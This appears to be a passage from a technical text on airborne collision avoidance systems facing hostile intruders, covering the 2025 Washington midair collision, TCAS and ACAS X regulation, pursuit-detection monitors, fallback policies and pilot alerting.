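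Engineers can fly real pursuits with small drones, as Tang and colleagues did indoors, because they can afford to lose one. Those flights can show whether a simulator represents small drones well, but they are less informative about airliners, which respond far more slowly and have human pilots. For large aircraft, almost all the evidence about hostile intruders has to come from simulation and proofs. Flight tests can still support that evidence by confirming how quickly the ownship climbs, how accurate its sensors are and how long its pilots take to respond.

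### Washington, 29 January 2025

A regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport at night collided with a US Army helicopter about 278 feet above the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter had a working transponder, and the jet's TCAS was tracking it. Nineteen seconds before the collision, when the jet was at 448 feet, TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic". It issued no resolution advisory because the jet was below the 900-foot limit for those advisories.

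The NTSB concluded that TCAS had operated as designed. The causes it identified were mostly outside TCAS. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to the runway's approach path and had not acted on warnings about the risk. Controllers relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The helicopter crew reported the jet in sight without positively identifying it.

A conflict alert sounded in the control tower 26 seconds before the collision. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction.

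TCAS met its specification, which excluded resolution advisories at the height where the two routes crossed. A reviewer who looked only at TCAS would have found no fault, and one who looked only at the helicopter route might have assumed TCAS would be a last defence. Someone has to compare the conditions under which each layer of protection works and look for encounters that none of them covers.

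MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the same encounter with different equipment. The table shows how much each change reduced the risk of an NMAC.

| Change | Reduction in NMAC risk |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with resolution advisories down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr, the draft helicopter version, on the helicopter only | More than 50% |

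Replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier, but that would not have been enough, because ACAS Xa currently has the same altitude limits.

These results are conditional on a very small U, a single reconstructed encounter. The laboratory ran each case at least 100 times with different sensor errors and assumed that pilots obeyed every first resolution advisory after five seconds. That assumption may be optimistic for a crew turning onto final approach at night. When investigators gave two crews a traffic advisory at the same point in a flight simulator, both pilots in one crew rated their workload as intolerable, and their captain abandoned the approach.

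Advisories nearer the ground could also cause new problems, such as needless manoeuvres during landing. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA evaluate a lower limit before requiring it.

### What regulators require

American and European regulators now accept ACAS Xa, but neither requires airlines to replace TCAS with it. The FAA stopped certifying new TCAS designs in March 2022, although manufacturers can keep producing existing ones. A European regulation that took effect in March 2025 recognised ACAS Xa as a suitable system. The standard for ACAS Xr was still a draft in January 2026.

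The Washington collision may lead to stricter American rules. The NTSB asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new aircraft and on existing ones that must carry TCAS. It also asked the FAA to require *ADS-B In*, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, wherever aircraft must already broadcast their own. The Air Current reports that the FAA promised to begin writing equipment rules but was vague about what they would contain.

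In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act by 396 votes to 10 (CBS News, *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*). Victims' families objected that the technology it relies on was not ready for sale and that industry would ask for waivers. The bill would require ACAS Xr on civil helicopters and similar aircraft in the airspace around the busiest airports, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026).

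The Senate had passed a different bill. On 17 November 2026 two leading senators announced a compromise that would require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reports that the provisions for military aircraft were still unsettled and that Congress had not yet passed the bill.

RTCA published standards for ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones, in 2020 and for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, in 2022. Both systems can order turns as well as climbs and descents, because many drones climb slowly. Manufacturers can use the standards as a basis for seeking approval, but the standards alone do not require drone operators to install either system.

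Rules for learned components are less developed. In 2024 the FAA published a non-binding roadmap for assuring the safety of artificial intelligence, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued non-binding guidance on machine learning. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certifying systems with neural networks would require new regulatory processes. The acceptance of ACAS X sets only a limited precedent, because the core of ACAS X is a fixed table that is computed from a stated model and that engineers can inspect entry by entry.

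The approval process that Katz and colleagues describe does not require a test against an intruder that is trying to collide. One provision of the ALERT Act would help against falsified signals. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *alert act section by section*, any system that issues resolution advisories would have to base them on at least two sources of data, so an attacker might have to falsify both. A system could meet this design requirement without being tested against a simulated attacker, so a buyer worried about hostile intruders has to ask for such tests separately.

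### Noticing an intruder outside U

No uncertainty set covers every case, so designers can also have the system check in flight whether the intruder still fits the assumptions. ACAS X already does this for position data by interrogating the intruder's transponder to check its broadcast position. If the broadcast proves invalid, ACAS X can still base advisories on the transponder's replies.

Ghazanfari and colleagues list further checks, such as comparing a signal's arrival times at several receivers, looking for the aircraft with a camera and rejecting tracks that no aircraft could fly. These can expose a false aircraft, but a real pursuer passes all of them because it is where it appears to be.

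To detect pursuit, a monitor has to examine how the intruder flies. Suppose the monitor adds up the intruder's accelerations towards the ownship's altitude over the last n seconds. Under the 2010 planner's model, where the accelerations have a standard deviation of 1 foot per second squared, this sum has a standard deviation of √n. An intruder that steadily accelerates towards the ownship's altitude at 1 foot per second squared produces a sum of n, which is √n standard deviations above the mean.

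| Alarm threshold | Time to reach it | Time above it by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 9 s | About 5 seconds per hour of tracking |
| 5 standard deviations | 25 s | About 1 second per 1,000 hours |

The lower threshold gives frequent false alarms, and the higher one takes up most of the time available for avoidance. These figures assume perfect measurements and traffic that behaves exactly like the model. The model gives levelling off after a climb a near-zero probability, so the monitor could mistake that routine manoeuvre for an attack. The richer radar-based model would reduce such errors, but an attacker who knows the threshold can still fly normally until the last few seconds.

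### Switching to a fallback

When the monitor raises an alarm, the system can switch to a simpler policy that covers more intruders, such as the worst-case manoeuvre from a pursuit-evasion game. This fallback can guarantee separation only if the ownship is still outside the fallback's unsafe set. In an earlier example, a climb took 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet on an intruder that stayed level. If the monitor takes nine seconds to raise the alarm, the detection and climb together take nearly 20 seconds, and longer if the intruder climbs too. The designer therefore has to test the monitor and the fallback together, starting from the moment the intruder's behaviour changes.

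A system can also fall back on doing less. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS withholds a resolution advisory if its estimate of the intruder's track is very uncertain. This avoids sending the crew in the wrong direction on poor data, but leaves them to choose a manoeuvre themselves.

An intruder that can trigger the fallback at will could also exploit it to push the ownship towards a third aircraft, or to make a satellite waste propellant. Designers can delay switching to the fallback until the evidence is stronger, but the ownship then has less time to escape.

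### Alerting a human

A person may recognise a situation that the designers left out of the model, but needs time to understand the alert and act on it. Below 900 feet, TCAS relies entirely on the pilots to do this. In the Washington collision, the jet's crew did not detect the helicopter until about one second before impact, although the traffic advisory had come 18 seconds earlier. Under the airline's manual, pilots were to look for the other aircraft after a traffic advisory but not to manoeuvre on the advisory alone.

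More informative alerts would help. The NTSB cites research in which traffic alerts made pilots' visual searches eight times as effective. It calculated that a display using ADS-B In could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and told them the helicopter's direction, distance and relative height.

An earlier alert is useful only if someone hears or sees it. An application on the helicopter crew's tablets could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision. But their helmets could not receive its sound, and Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets on those low-level routes because flying took all their attention.

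The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft may be on the ground, connected by radio. Ghazanfari and colleagues list jamming and false commands among the threats to that link. An attacker who jams it can block the alert or the pilot's response, so the aircraft also needs a fallback that works without the pilot.
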